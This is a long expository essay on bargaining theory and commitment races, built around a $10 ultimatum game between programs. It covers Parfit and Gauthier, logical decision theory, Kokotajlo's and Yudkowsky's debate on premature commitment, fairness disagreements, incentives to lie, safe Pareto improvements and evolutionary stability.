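Gauthier later revised his principle to require that one *still* have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better, which lets the victim hand over the coconut. Parfit then changes the story so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved the man's life, making the disposition good for him on the whole. Under the revised principle he must again die rather than give up a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed and he would soon be free. A Proposer's duty to hold out would similarly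 depend on its past earnings. After a single even split with a responsive Responder, it would be $4 ahead and would have to keep applying the cap to fixed rejecters until its losses had used up that gain.

Parfit suggests that Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be making one's life go better at the time of the act. Under this revised condition, the man can give up the coconut, but Gauthier loses much of his argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but often doesn't help them later, when they could break it in secret. The cap has the same weakness. In its last game, with T9 already there and nobody left to deter, a Proposer gains nothing by being disposed to hold out, so it should offer $9, and a Responder that can predict this will become T9.

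Parfit also thinks that the principle justifies plainly crazy acts. In a case he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning achieves nothing, since the robber saw him take the drug and already knows that threats won't work. It is still rational on Gauthier's principle, because it results from an advantageous disposition.

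There is less disagreement on the practical question than all this suggests. The self-interest theory also tells people to acquire advantageous dispositions if they can, and Parfit denies only that acting on them must be rational. But whether such acts are considered rational may matter to someone who has no drug or program to bind them. Gauthier argues that a country's leaders could not form an intention to retaliate against an attack if they believed that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit replies that if retaliation would be pointless and suicidal, as Gauthier concedes, it is hard to see how the leaders could persuade themselves that it was rational.

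### The logical decision theorist's reply

A logical decision theorist also holds that the Proposer should obey a bad roll, but doesn't need Gauthier's principle to justify this. The Proposer is choosing a policy, and the policy affects how many Responders become T9. A responsive Responder decides whether to become T9 by predicting what the Proposer will do when it meets T9, so the refusal itself helps deter it. In the robbery, the robber's choice doesn't depend on predicting what the man will do after taking the drug. The robber reacts to seeing him take it, and would react the same way if the man then sat quietly in a chair. Burning the manuscripts brings no benefit under any policy, so logical decision theory doesn't support it.

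The island case is less clear-cut. The victim escapes slavery because the other man expects him to ignore threats. This policy will occasionally go wrong when the other man forgets, but a logical decision theorist would accept that risk if such lapses are rare enough. It could also allow exceptions, which should be judged by the extra threats they invite. Giving up a coconut when rescuers are already on the beach invites very few. Giving in whenever the other man seems to have forgotten is more dangerous, because he could pretend to forget or stop trying to remember.

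Parfit's basic objection still applies, because a Proposer facing T9 knows that this Responder was not deterred, and that refusing will cost it a dollar and benefit nobody in the present game. In Yudkowsky's account of the "updateless" versions of logical decision theory, an agent can still count how its policy affected what it was likely to face, even after seeing what it actually faces. A critic can reasonably ask why the agent should give weight to possibilities that it knows didn't happen.

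If more than a tenth of Responders are responsive, Parfit can agree that capped Proposers end up richer and advise everyone to become one, so their greater wealth doesn't settle the disagreement. The two views give different advice only to a Proposer that can't bind itself but whose choice others can predict. Such a Proposer will follow the dice if it accepts logical decision theory, whereas if it accepts Parfit's view and acts on it, it will offer $9 when it meets T9, and responsive Responders will exploit this.

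To do so sensibly, the Proposer needs an estimate of *s*. If it holds out, it has to ask how many Responders would have become rigid if its decision procedure had yielded. Functional decision theory has no satisfactory account of such questions, and this is its weakest point. The Proposer can make a rough guess from what it knows about who writes programs like T9 and what they can predict. Against a $9 demand the guess needn't be precise, since anything comfortably above 10% favours the cap. Against a $6 demand, the Proposer would have to believe that at least two in five Responders were deciding whether to be rigid based on what it does.

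## Who binds himself first, and what the other side sees

A Proposer can bind itself with a program that always offers $1, just as a Responder can with T9. If each side installs its rule before learning anything about the other, the Proposer offers $1, T9 rejects it, and both get nothing. Either rule would have earned $9 against an opponent that adapted to it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that consequentialists are prone to commitment races. He uses the term narrowly, for agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice produced the options they now face. Such agents are "cowards", because they usually give in to credible threats, and "bullies", because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. Whoever commits first among them can largely dictate what the others do,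 so each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

A small model, an original illustration and not a published result, shows how strong the pressure can be. Each player either binds itself to getting $9 or waits and adapts to what it sees. If both wait, they are assumed to split the money evenly. One player's earnings are as follows.

| | The other binds | The other waits |
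| --- | --- | --- |
| Bind | $0 | $9 |
| Wait | $1 | $5 |

A player does better by binding unless the other is more than 80% likely to bind too. If both players reason this way and neither can tell what the other will do, they reach an equilibrium in which each binds 80% of the time. In 64% of games, both bind and get nothing. Each player averages $1.80, compared with the $5 each would get if both waited.

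An agent that commits early may also commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a pot of money grow. Both gain if the game goes on long enough, but each would like to end it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was lucky she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo once resolved to follow an updateless decision theory from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

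A commenter on the post suggested conditional commitments, which would let an agent bind itself now and make exceptions for things it might learn later. The reply was that the agent still has to choose the exceptions. While choosing them, it may realise that some opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and a cowardly agent would then make an exception for that opponent.

### What "first" means

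In a commitment race, who is "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose a Responder installs T9 on Monday, and on Friday a Proposer that hasn't heard about it binds itself to offering $1. Both get nothing, so acting earlier doesn't help the Responder. If the Proposer had read T9's code on Thursday and adapted, the Responder would have counted as first.

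A later commitment can determine an earlier one. If a Proposer predicts in March that a Responder will install T9 in June, and therefore commits itself to offering $9, the Responder has secured that offer three months before installing the rule.

This makes thinking risky for an agent that yields. Predicting what others will do can reveal their commitments, so the longer such an agent thinks, the more likely it is to discover one it will give in to. An agent too simple to make the prediction doesn't have this problem. Kokotajlo worries that artificial agents will face more of this pressure than people do, because they can bind themselves by changing their code and others may find their commitments easier to believe. He says he isn't certain that it is a big problem.

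### Yudkowsky's reply

In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky answered that commitment races occur only between agents who in some sense "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent that seems committed. If someone demanded $6 from him, he would agree with slightly less than 5/6 probability, so the demand would earn no more on average than asking for $5. Committing before he does wouldn't help them, because his answer doesn't depend on the order.

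He also had a more general reason for doubt. He invented timeless decision theory, an early logical decision theory, because he didn't believe that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He recommends being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever moves "logically first" gets $9, especially if the winner is supposed to be the agent with less computing power.

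In the model above, his reply adds the capped offer rule as a third option. Binding is unprofitable against players who use that rule, but it still earns $9 from anyone who waits and yields.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed. By his definition, someone who follows the cap isn't a consequentialist, and he expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these cases well. He was less confident that the artificial general intelligences people build will do so. Their designers might give them causal decision theory or another standard account of rationality, or the systems might adopt one early, before they have good judgment.

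He also gave some reasons for optimism. Harsh commitments benefit those who make them only if enough others give in, and evolution and culture have given people many defences against exploitation. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most places, because governments suppress it. An artificial agent could have a built-in defence, such as a classifier that recognises when a course of action would let others exploit it. This would work only as long as adversaries couldn't find cases it missed.

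### Opponents who don't adapt

One objection in the thread was that the would-be exploiter may reason exactly as the fair player does. It may expect to lose bargaining power if it compromises to avoid conflict, and so adopt its own firm rule against accepting less than $9. It may even refuse to revise the beliefs that led to this rule, for the same reason. The cap keeps this opponent from profiting, but the fair player still loses most of what it could have had.

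Kokotajlo replied that being hurt is different from being exploited, because exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. An agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, though others may still carry out their threats. The objector accepted this but called it "kind of trivially true", and added that an opponent who carries out a costly threat isn't necessarily being obviously stupid. The opponent may have made a reasonable bet on meeting someone who yields. If it won't revise that bet, it is already a fixed rejecter when the Proposer meets it.

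DiGiovanni, who helped propose the renegotiation routine for program games, raised further objections. Even the prisoner's dilemma has many program equilibria, so the agents still have to settle on one. Yudkowsky's argument assumed common knowledge, which players in a commitment race lack when they choose their programs. DiGiovanni also doubts that all superintelligent agents will converge on the same decision procedure, since well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in the standard thought experiments.

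Convergence matters because a logical decision theorist considers that its opponent may be making the same choice for the same reasons. A participant in a 2009 discussion noticed that such an agent can't simply plan to think less than its opponent, because the opponent may decide to think less too. In the model, an agent facing an exact copy of itself should wait, since binding itself would leave both with nothing.

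Waiting can be the better choice even if the link is imperfect. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent with probability *r*, and otherwise waits. Binding then earns an average of 9(1 − *r*) dollars and waiting always earns $5, so waiting is better if *r* is more than 4/9, or about 44%. DiGiovanni sees no compelling reason to expect such a strong link between agents that have never met. He also cites Sylvester Kollin's argument that real agents can only approximate functional decision theory, and are extremely unlikely to use the same approximations unless they are copies.

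### Punishing someone's idea of fairness

Another commenter turned Yudkowsky's reasoning against him. The cap is supposed to shape the other side's incentives, which assumes that the other side will make its best reply. But the other side can also try to shape the player's incentives. It can check what division the player's program treats as fair, and punish the player more the further that division is from what it considers fair. If the player makes its best reply to this policy, it will change what it treats as fair.

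A crude version in the $10 game is a Responder that accepts $8 from any Proposer certain to offer it, but refuses every offer from a Proposer that caps its offers at $5. Against this Responder, a Proposer earns nothing if it keeps the cap and $2 if it gives way.

However, the Responder takes a bigger risk than if it just demanded $8. A plain $8 demand would average nearly $5 against capped Proposers, while this program gets nothing from them. To average more than $5, the program needs more than five in eight Proposers to give up their caps. So whether the threat is worth making depends on what the Responder believes about Proposers before it commits. The commenter worried that an agent that starts out believing most others will predict it and adapt has a reason to be stubborn, and that two stubborn agents may both be wrong.

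Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play as if each picked a level of sophistication and the higher level got $9. He expects sufficiently smart agents to play in a way that gives opponents no incentive to be more sophisticated than they are. If an opponent tried to win the $9 by picking the higher level, he would refuse every offer below $9 whatever level the opponent picked, as T9 does with everyone.

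The commenter replied that anyone who holds out this way also loses money when the other side doesn't give in. Besides, the view that a policy shouldn't reward sophistication is already a notion of fairness, and the commenter saw no reason to assume that most superintelligent agents would share it.

Nobody in the discussion could derive the right answer from a general theory. A commenter who had formulated several versions of updateless decision theory had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. The commenter didn't know how to generalise, even informally, what Yudkowsky would do in one particular game, and thought the solution might be that everyone races as cleverly as they can.

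Yudkowsky agreed that there is "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He had meant to describe properties a solution should have, and didn't claim to have a good way of reaching one from first principles. This concession matters because his case against commitment races depends on rational agents arriving at something like the cap by themselves.

### Refusing to look

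A commitment can't influence someone who doesn't know about it, so one defence is to avoid finding out about it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post gave the example of a driver in a game of chicken who puts on a blindfold. The other driver then gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver can't see this.

A Proposer that doesn't read the Responder's program has to make the same offer to every Responder. If that offer is $5, a Responder that knows the Proposer doesn't read its program has no reason to become T9.

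Kokotajlo answered that the other side can still see a player who refuses to look. Visibly refusing to look works like a commitment to act on what one already believes. A Proposer that does this could just as well offer $1. A Responder that sees this and hasn't yet bound itself will accept if it cares only about its own money, leaving the Proposer with $9. If the Responder was also refusing to look and has already become T9, both get nothing. Refusing to look therefore protects a player against the other's commitment, but it can also be a way of racing to commit first.

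The Proposer may also have to pay to see the Responder's program. Morgan and Vardy's result that even a small cost of looking can destroy the value of commitment is easy to reproduce here. Suppose the Proposer must pay one cent to read the program, which is either T9 or one that accepts any offer.

- If every Responder accepts anything, the Proposer saves the cent and offers $1. A lone Responder that becomes T9 goes unnoticed and gets nothing.
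- If every Responder is T9, the Proposer again saves the cent and offers $9. No Responder can do better by changing.

Both situations are stable, and what Proposers expect before they look now decides who gets the $9.

Mistakes can restore the advantage of T9. If more than one Responder in a hundred is T9 by accident and most of the rest accept anything, looking is worth the cent, so the Proposer will look and offer $9 to any T9. Morgan and Vardy similarly found that commitment regains its value under some solution concepts that assume players aren't fully rational.

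Even a Proposer that looks at the Responder's code may not learn much. DiGiovanni points out that an agent reading another's shared code must also verify that the code really governs the other's behaviour.

### Choosing first and looking afterwards

One argument, made in April 2025, is that advanced agents can avoid a race to commit first by controlling when they learn what the other side has chosen. Each side would think for as long as it needed, bind itself to a reasonable demand and only then simulate the other. On this view, an agent only has to choose before it reads the other's commitment and before its own deliberations become too long for the other to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so neither side has to rush.

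The two demands might still not match, so the proposal includes a gradual penalty. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51% of a pie. They start with half each, and each destroys whatever the other has above 49%. Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share ends up below 51%. They end up with 47% each, a small loss.

But the loss grows quickly with the size of the demands. If both sides demand the same amount *d*, and *d* is more than $5, each gets 20 − 3*d* dollars. Two demands for $5.50 leave each side with $3.50, and two demands for $6 leave each with $2. From about $6.67 upwards, both get nothing. The penalty therefore doesn't help two players who have each committed to $9, and the proposal depends on both players having already chosen more moderate demands.

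The argument also depends on the agents being able to think about bargaining without learning about each other. The day after posting it, its author put the chance that it works at 75%, because agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately enough to be influenced. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw involving yielding to agents that become rocks without foreseeing how others will treat them. The author still thought the penalty might keep small mismatches from turning into disasters, but no longer relied on the claim that influence is easy to avoid.

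An agent's general beliefs about its opponents can make it yield, even if it never imagines a particular one. Suppose a Proposer has never seen its Responder's code but believes that the Responder is either T5 or T9. If it thinks T9 is more than 80% likely, it earns more on average by offering $9 than by offering $5. To avoid yielding, it would have to ignore these beliefs as well as the code, or adopt something like the cap.

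Kokotajlo suggests a more modest version, in which an agent keeps thinking but puts off considering what hostile agents might commit to until it has found good general principles for bargaining. This could reduce the danger of premature commitments, provided the agent doesn't accidentally learn too much about the others first.

### Commitments that can still be cancelled

If players are going to commit in haste anyway, it would help to let them undo it. *Boomerang*, a proposal on LessWrong, describes a protocol for this. The players make their commitments through a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, which records when it received each one. The basic rules are as follows:

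- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Until then, the player who made it can decide to cancel.
- Before the delay ends, the player submits a hash of its final decision, with some random text added so that nobody can guess the contents. It reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who finds out the decision too early may cancel the commitment, which discourages players from leaking it.
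- A player's decision may depend on another player's decision only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

In the post's example, Alice and Bob play chicken. Alice commits to driving straight, and one second later Bob does the same, because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob's commitment becomes binding one second after Alice's, so he can submit the decision "cancel mine unless Alice cancels hers". Alice keeps her commitment, and Bob swerves.

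In the $10 game, the protocol could likewise help a Proposer that commits to offering $1 without seeing that the Responder has just registered T9. The Proposer cancels its commitment, offers $9 and keeps $1, so the players no longer waste the whole $10. But the Responder gets $8 more than the Proposer merely for registering a second earlier. The protocol replaces the race to commit before learning about the other side with a race to register first.

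Always canceling when T9 has registered first also fits badly with the capped offer rule. A Proposer that does this is a yielding proposer, and gives Responders a reason to register T9. To deter them, the Proposer would sometimes have to keep its own commitment, which brings back the risk of getting nothing.

An additional rule lets the players negotiate a better outcome by allowing the earlier player to make its decision depend on a later commitment, if the later player agrees. In the example, driving straight while Bob swerves is worth 10 to Alice, and swerving into a shrubbery costs Bob 20. Bob can propose that they both stop, that he publicly call Alice the tougher driver, and that he pay her 1. She then gets 11, and he loses only 1. In the $10 game, the players can't improve on a split of $9 and $1 this way, because they have already divided all the money and any change would make one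 of them worse off.

A commenter objected that the first player would prefer a commitment it couldn't cancel, and that a revocable one is a "meaningless statement of intent". The reply was that the first player loses nothing under the protocol, because it can keep its commitment and the second player can't influence that decision. The option to cancel helps a second player that committed only because it hadn't learned of the first player's commitment in time.

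The protocol works only if making a commitment elsewhere is more expensive or less credible, and the post describes getting everyone to use it as probably the hardest part of the proposal. A player might also get round the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a reliable proxy to add the random text and submit the hash. A Responder that can rewrite its own code doesn't need a proxy, because it can turn itself into T9 without using the shared system.

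## When the two sides disagree about what is fair

A Proposer using the capped offer rule penalises every demand above the fair share, so a Responder that sincerely thinks it deserves $6 loses as much as one that makes the same demand insincerely. The Proposer can't safely make an exception for sincere Responders, because others would then have a reason to fake sincerity, or to rewrite themselves until they really believed they deserved more.

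Suppose the Proposer thinks $5 each is fair, while the Responder thinks it should get $6 and the Proposer $4. Neither wants more than what it considers fair, but each protects itself against exploitation. The Responder always accepts $6 and accepts $5 with probability 4/5, so the Proposer averages $4 from either offer. The Proposer reads this rule and holds the Responder's average to $5, which it can do by tossing a coin to choose between offering $6 and $5. The Responder gets $6 from the first offer and an average of $4 from the second.

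The Proposer then averages $4 and the Responder $5. One game in ten ends in a refusal, so the players together lose $1 on average. The table, an original calculation, compares these averages with the results when one or both players are rigid. Every probability is exactly at its limit, and players who stay safely below it lose a few cents more.

| Proposer | Responder | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
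| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always offers $5 | Refuses less than $6 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Always offers $5 | Accepts $5 with probability 4/5 | $4 | $4 | $2 |
| Caps the $6 demand | Refuses less than $6 | $3.33 | $5 | $1.67 |
| Caps the $6 demand | Accepts $5 with probability 4/5 | $4 | $5 | $1 |

Two players with fixed thresholds lose the whole $10 if they disagree by one dollar about what is fair. When both randomize, their average combined loss equals the gap between their ideas of fairness. If the Responder thinks it deserves *f*_R and the Proposer thinks the Responder deserves only *f*_P, the Responder's rule limits the Proposer's average payoff to 10 − *f*_R, and the Proposer's rule limits the Responder's to *f*_P. Together they receive 10 − (*f*_R − *f*_P), so a $3 disagreement leaves them with $7 on average.

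### Why the theory does not supply the fair share

Rational players don't have to agree on which division is fair. Equal utility can't be the standard, because the players' utilities have no common unit. Bargaining theorists have found several standards that don't need one. Two of the best known are John Nash's, from 1950, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's, from 1975. Both measure each player's gain relative to what it would get without a deal.

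- The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest *product* of the two gains.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which both players get the same *fraction* of the most they could have gained.

Doubling one player's units changes neither answer. It doubles every product, and it doubles both that player's gain and its maximum.

Now suppose a creditor will seize anything the Responder receives above $6, and the players can divide the $10 in any way, down to the cent. If the Responder gets *x* dollars, up to $6, the product of the gains is (10 − *x*)*x*, which is largest at $5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is $10 for the Proposer and $6 for the Responder, so (10 − *x*)/10 = *x*/6. The Responder gets $3.75 and the Proposer $6.25, each 62.5% of its maximum.

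The Nash solution is $5 with or without the creditor. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because the creditor lowers what the Responder could have hoped for. I know of no neutral test that would settle whether the creditor should affect the split, and each player can sincerely prefer the solution that gives it more money. If the Responder insists on Nash and the Proposer on Kalai–Smorodinsky, their caps cost them $1.25 on average.

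### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

In the discussion under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Stuart Armstrong suggested a simple way to settle such disputes. Each player names an outcome it considers fair, then receives the amount that the other player's outcome assigns to it. Suppose the Proposer names $5 each, and the Responder names $4 for the Proposer and $6 for itself. The Proposer then gets $4 and the Responder gets $5, the same as when both randomize.

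In the post's example, one player considers (12, 12) fair and the other considers (11, 13) fair. Yudkowsky's principle lets them settle on (10, 11), while Armstrong's rule gives them (11, 12), which is better for both.

Under this rule nobody gains by exaggerating, because a player's idea of fairness affects only the other's payoff. For the same reason, a player loses nothing by being harsh. If the Responder declares that the Proposer deserves only $1, the Proposer's payoff falls from $4 to $1 while the Responder still gets $5. This indifference makes "pirates" dangerous, and one commenter noted that a player could also use it to make threats without losing anything. Armstrong replied that every system has this weakness. Even someone chosen at random to dictate the outcome can promise to be kinder or crueller depending on what the other promises.

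Yudkowsky's rule punishes harshness, but it punishes honest players too. In the $5 and $6 example, the exponent of 1.01 adds about a cent to the $1 loss, while an exponent of 2 would raise the loss to about $1.29. Removing the punishment entirely gives Armstrong's rule. One commenter called the punishment "training wheels" for cooperation, and expected it to shrink towards zero among intelligent agents that could read each other's decision procedures.

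### Lying about what one wants

Bargaining solutions also depend on what the players say they want. Armstrong proved in *In the Pareto World Liars Prosper* that this always leaves opportunities to gain by lying. His proof covers any procedure that takes the players' stated utilities and returns an outcome, possibly a lottery, provided the procedure is efficient and treats the players alike when their stated utilities are symmetrical.

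The proof compares two situations. Each pair of numbers gives X's utility, then Y's.

- In the first, the options are (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (0.6, 0.6), (0.95, 0.95) and (1, 0). Honest players get (0.95, 0.95). Y could lie and say that this option is worth only 0.4 to it.
- In the second, the options are (0, 1), (0.4, 0.6), (0.55, 0.55), (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0). Honest players get (0.55, 0.55). X could lie and say that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6 to it and that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95.

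Both lies produce the same stated figures, so the procedure must return the same outcome. To be efficient according to those figures, that outcome has to be (0.95, 0.4) or a lottery between it and either (0, 1) or (1, 0). A lottery with (0, 1) gives the lying Y a true payoff of more than 0.95. The other options give the lying X at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. One of the two lies therefore benefits the player who tells it. A commenter pointed out that economists already had results of this kind, such as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

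A simple lie can increase the Responder's share. Suppose the Responder dislikes risk, so that *x* dollars are worth √*x* to it. The Nash solution then gives it $3.33, but if it claims to value every dollar equally, it gets $5. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) describes an earlier result that players dividing a single good under the Nash solution do best to report their least risk-averse utility function.

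A liar who knows the other side's preferences can do far more damage. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under either solution, such a liar can obtain any available outcome that both players prefer to no deal. It only has to claim that every other outcome is worse for it than no deal. In the $10 game, the Responder would claim to prefer no deal to any offer below $9. T9 behaves as if this claim were true. If both players lie this way, they usually end up with no deal.

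Flipping a coin and letting the winner decide removes the incentive to lie. In the $10 game this costs nothing on average, since the winner takes $9 and each player averages $5. But in Armstrong's first situation, each would average 0.5 instead of 0.95. A Responder that thinks it deserves $6 may also object to a fair coin.

Another remedy, which Armstrong lists in *Lying in Negotiations*, is to discover the other side's true preferences, for instance by inspecting its code. That would expose a liar, but not an agent that had rewritten its utility function, because its new preferences would be real.

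### An outcome that everyone accepts

The 2017 post *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the 2013 idea to any number of players and proves that some outcome is acceptable to all of them if their ideas of fairness meet a certain condition.

Each player chooses a probability distribution over a finite set of actions. Each also has a *fair set*, the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, though it may be happy to exploit others. Write *x* for everyone's choices together and *x*ᵢ for player *i*'s. The condition is that a map *K*ᵢ exists, from *x* to a set of acceptable replies for player *i*, such that

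*x* is in player *i*'s fair set exactly when *x*ᵢ is in *K*ᵢ(*x*).

The set of acceptable replies must never be empty, so a player always has some way to avoid feeling exploited. Any mixture of two acceptable replies must be acceptable too. The map must also have a closed graph, which roughly means that the limit of a series of acceptable cases is itself acceptable.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one *x* that lies in every player's fair set. The procedure picks an outcome from this common set such that no other outcome in the set is better for everyone. Such an outcome exists because one can maximise the first player's utility over the set, then the second player's among the outcomes that remain, and so on.

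In one of the post's examples, two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each one's utility is twice the other's probability of cooperating minus its own. Full cooperation gives each of them 1. But each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always does, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome both accept gives each a utility *u* with

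*u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*),

or about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8, so the penalty costs each of them about 0.03.

The $10 game also meets the condition. Suppose the Proposer's fair set contains the outcomes in which the Responder averages at most $5, and the Responder's fair set contains those in which the Proposer averages at most $4. The Proposer can always keep the outcome in its own fair set by offering $1, and the Responder can do the same by refusing. The procedure again gives the Proposer $4 and the Responder $5.

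The theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If each player thinks the other deserves only $1, each gets $1 and they lose the other $8. The theorem also doesn't always select a single outcome. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma insists only that it cooperate, and the other objects only to getting less than its opponent, any amount of cooperation by the second player is acceptable and efficient.

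### Making failure less costly

The players could also reduce the damage their disagreement does without resolving it. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on such changes.

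The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In the paper's example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. A representative does better with an army than without one, whatever the other side does. If both demand the desert with armies, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0.

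The countries could agree to forbid armies and tell their representatives to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The representatives would then face the same choices and stakes as before, so they should decide the same way. A harmless dispute worth 1 to each country would replace any war, and a country that would have won the desert would still win it.

This requires each country to control what its representative cares about, which outsiders may find hard to check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids the problem with a "token game". The players first agree how they will act in the real game for each combination of token moves. They then write their token moves on paper, reveal them at the same time and act as agreed. Others can check afterwards whether they kept their promises.

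*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments and outside bettors. In the $10 game, the method with bettors would have the players first sell a bettor the right to the $10 if the offer is refused. They then go through the offer and answer on paper. If the answer is yes, they divide the money as offered. If it is no, they collect the $10 anyway and give it to the bettor. When the players disagree about whether $5 or $6 is fair, refusals occur 10% of the time, so the right is worth $1. Sharing that equally raises their averages to $4.50 and $5.50, so together they no longer lose anything on average.

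The bettor has to pay before the players commit themselves to any strategy. Otherwise they could raise the price by making refusals more likely.

The Center on Long-Term Risk emphasises two examples, simulated conflict and surrogate goals. In the first, agents bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war. In the second, an agent gives its successor an additional goal, so that others threaten this goal instead of the original one. The successor must be about as likely to give in as the original agent was, or others won't switch to threatening the new goal.

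Neither requires the sides to agree on what is fair. Each side makes the same demands as before, so the change doesn't make a clash more likely or either side easier to exploit. For the same reason, it doesn't settle whether the Responder should get $5 or $6.

### When each side has reason to agree

An agent may fear that the other side will bargain harder once failure costs less. The $10 game shows why. Suppose the players agree that after a refusal they will split the money evenly one time in five, so each averages $1. This is the guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation routine would provide. (The calculations that follow are original.)

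T9 gets $9 from a yielding Proposer because refusing would cost that Proposer its only dollar. With the fallback, the Proposer gets $1 even if it refuses. A Responder planning to become T9 would therefore join only if the Proposer promised to make the same offers it would make if the Responder didn't join. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this property *participation independence*.

A capped Proposer faces the opposite problem. If it meets the $9 demand 55% of the time, the fallback raises T9's average from $4.95 to $5.40, and the demand becomes profitable. The Proposer can prevent this by setting its cap just under 50% for every Responder, whether or not that Responder joins. If T9 joins, it then averages just under $5. The Proposer averages $1, the same as if it yielded, so deterring T9 no longer costs it anything.

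If a T9 doesn't join, the lower cap costs the Proposer about 5 cents. The Proposer would have kept the cap at 55% if it had known that the T9 wouldn't join. Its policy therefore fails a stricter test, *foreknowledge independence*, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other wouldn't take part. Some researchers consider this test important, but the case for it is less clear.

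DiGiovanni and colleagues' result that a player loses nothing by joining assumes that there is no punishment, that the players choose their programs independently, and that they can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk now says that the main algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Offering the fallback only if the other side doesn't bargain harder seems like a simple fix, but the group hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works. The group also wants to know what happens when one side commits first, as in a commitment race.

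Even willing players must agree on which improvement to adopt, and some improvements favour one side. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Combining token games with payments made improvements much more common and more valuable. But payments tended to make it harder to choose among them, because payments can shift the gains from one side to the other.

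Finally, a player can rule out these improvements by committing too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI systems or their developers will do this by accident. A Responder that has turned itself into T9 has already done it, because T9 only compares the offer with $9 and so can't agree to a fallback.

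## What evolutionary models and experiments show

Whether T9 is profitable depends on how many Proposers yield to it, and evolutionary models describe how that number can change over time. Each player in these models follows a strategy without looking ahead or choosing a program. Strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or because other players copy them.

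### Stability in a population

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if a population that uses it can resist any small group of mutants, players with a different strategy. Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for what strategy *s* earns on average against *t*. Then *s* is evolutionarily stable if one of two conditions holds for every other strategy *t*:

- *u*(*s*, *s*) > *u*(*t*, *s*), so mutants do worse against the majority than the majority does against itself; or
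- *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*t*, *s*) and *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*t*, *t*), so mutants do equally well against the majority, but worse than the majority when the opponent is a mutant.

If the last comparison may also be a tie, *s* is only *neutrally stable*. Mutants can't gain an advantage, but selection doesn't remove them either.

Program equilibrium requires only that no player gain by switching, so it allows ties that evolutionary stability rules out. Suppose everyone uses the capped program as Proposer and T5 as Responder. A mutant that yields as Proposer earns the same as everyone else, because T5 never asks for more than $5, so the share of yielding Proposers can grow by chance. With a 55% cap, T9 earns more than T5 once that share passes 1 in 81.

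Selection doesn't then restore the cap, because the yielding program earns more against T9 and so spreads as T9 spreads. If players meet at random and Responders can't adapt their program to the Proposer they meet, the capped program never earns more than the yielding program.

### Fixed demands against adaptable players

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) studied a population in which pairs of players divide a pie and either player may be rigid. "Obstinate" players demand a fixed amount whoever they meet, while "sophisticated" players adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. In the $10 game, an obstinate player who demands $9 corresponds to T9, and a sophisticated player who accepts the remaining $1 corresponds to a yielding proposer.

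When the size of the pie is certain, selection favours obstinate players who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, find no evolutionarily stable population in this model, only a range of neutrally stable ones in which more than half of the players always demand exactly half and the rest adapt.

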